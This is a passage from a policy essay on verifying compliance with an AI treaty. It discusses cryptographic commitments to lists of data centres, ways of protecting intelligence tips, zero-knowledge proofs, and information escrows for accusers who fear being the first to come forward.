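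Each entry must also contain a random number. Without it, American analysts could hash the phrase "nothing here" and compare the result with the hashes they had seen to work out which points were empty. The inspectors supply a second random number, which proves that North Korea made the commitment after receiving it.

If the United States suspected an undeclared site, it would give North Korea the coordinates, and North Korea would have to show whether the site was on its list. If so, inspectors would visit it later as planned. If not, a special inspection would follow.

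B could commit to a list of its data centres in the same way, which might make it more willing to include military ones. But asking B to open the entry for a suspected building reveals to B that somebody suspects it. Adding decoys to the request doesn't help much if B is guilty, because B knows where its secret site is. If the treaty body asked about 50 of B's 2,000 large industrial buildings at random, the secret one would be among them only one time in 40, so B would take its inclusion seriously. For a suspected deliberate violation, inspectors should already be on their way before anyone asks B to open an entry.

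Commitments could also protect the tips, a use that Philippe and colleagues don't discuss. Every day the treaty body would publish one string, covering either all the tips it had received or an entry recording that there were none, so outsiders couldn't tell a busy day from a quiet one. A would get proof that its tip was in that day's record, so the director couldn't later claim that the tip had arrived after the inspection or had never arrived. Philippe and colleagues suggest linking each period's commitment to the previous one, which would make the history hard to rewrite.

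A could also use the record to show that it hadn't altered its images to match what the inspectors found. It could still cheat by depositing ten different accusations and revealing only the one that turned out to be right, so the reviewers should make it open all of them.

A commitment can't prove that a statement is true or complete. North Korea could leave a secret site off its list, and A could commit to a forged photograph. Philippe and colleagues rely on inspections to catch omissions. They also warn that hash functions can become less secure over time. Researchers have already produced two different documents with the same string under SHA-1, an older function. Using several functions together reduces this risk, because the combination can stay secure as long as one of them does.

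Later proposals extend this idea. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes how a state could limit its missiles without a treaty partner. The state would make a protected declaration and then show satellites a random selection of empty silos. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) adds zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that data satisfy a rule without revealing the data. B might use one to prove that the chips on its secret list stay below a limit, but the proof would cover only the chips B chose to list.

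### Holding an allegation until another arrives

An information escrow deals with a different problem, the reluctance to be the first to accuse. Ayres and Unkovic developed the idea in *Information Escrows* (2012), mainly for sexual harassment at universities. A victim gives a complaint to a trusted agent, who passes it to the authorities only when somebody else complains about the same person, so the victim knows she won't be the only accuser. The second complainant doesn't know about the first complaint, so she is less likely to have copied it.

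A small country that feared retaliation from B, or an engineer inside B, might deposit a tip on the same terms. Ayres and Unkovic suggest using escrows for whistleblowers because companies and governments often punish whistleblowers despite laws against retaliation.

However, many complaints never find a match. Ayres and Unkovic simulated a university where only 10 per cent of victims would complain directly. With an escrow, a harasser's chance of facing an investigation rose from about 27 to 31 per cent, but 74 per cent of the deposited complaints were never released. That share rose to 97 per cent when the agent waited for three complaints instead of two. If 70 per cent of victims would have complained anyway, the escrow did slight harm, because some of them deposited complaints that they would otherwise have made openly. The inputs were informal guesses by professors and students, so the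 direction of these results is more useful than the exact figures. In Nebraska, litigants deposited 252 secret offers in a similar system for settling lawsuits, and only one case settled.

The earlier figures for hidden data centres show a similar problem. If A and C each independently detect 60 per cent of 50 violating buildings, at least one of them will detect 42, but both will detect only 18. An escrow that waited for a match would hold back tips about the other 24, so it makes little sense for a government that would have reported its tip anyway.

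Matching would also be harder than it is for complaints about a named professor. A might deposit the coordinates of B's building, and C the name of a trading company. A simple comparison would miss the connection, so the agent would have to read and analyse both tips, and both governments would have to trust the agent with their intelligence. A dishonest government could deposit a guess about B and watch for an inspection, which would suggest that somebody else suspected B too.

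Matching allegations can both be false, and circular reporting could open the escrow even when there is only one source. B may also have committed a violation even if there is no match, since the only person who knows about it may already have made a deposit.

Ayres and Unkovic would let depositors go ahead alone at any time. An AI treaty could add an expiry date, after which the agent would give the treaty body a tearline even without a match. The depositor would have to agree to this in advance. For B's building, where a prohibited run takes about six days, the date would have to fall within a day or two. A tip about a small research team could wait longer, especially if its source was still working there.
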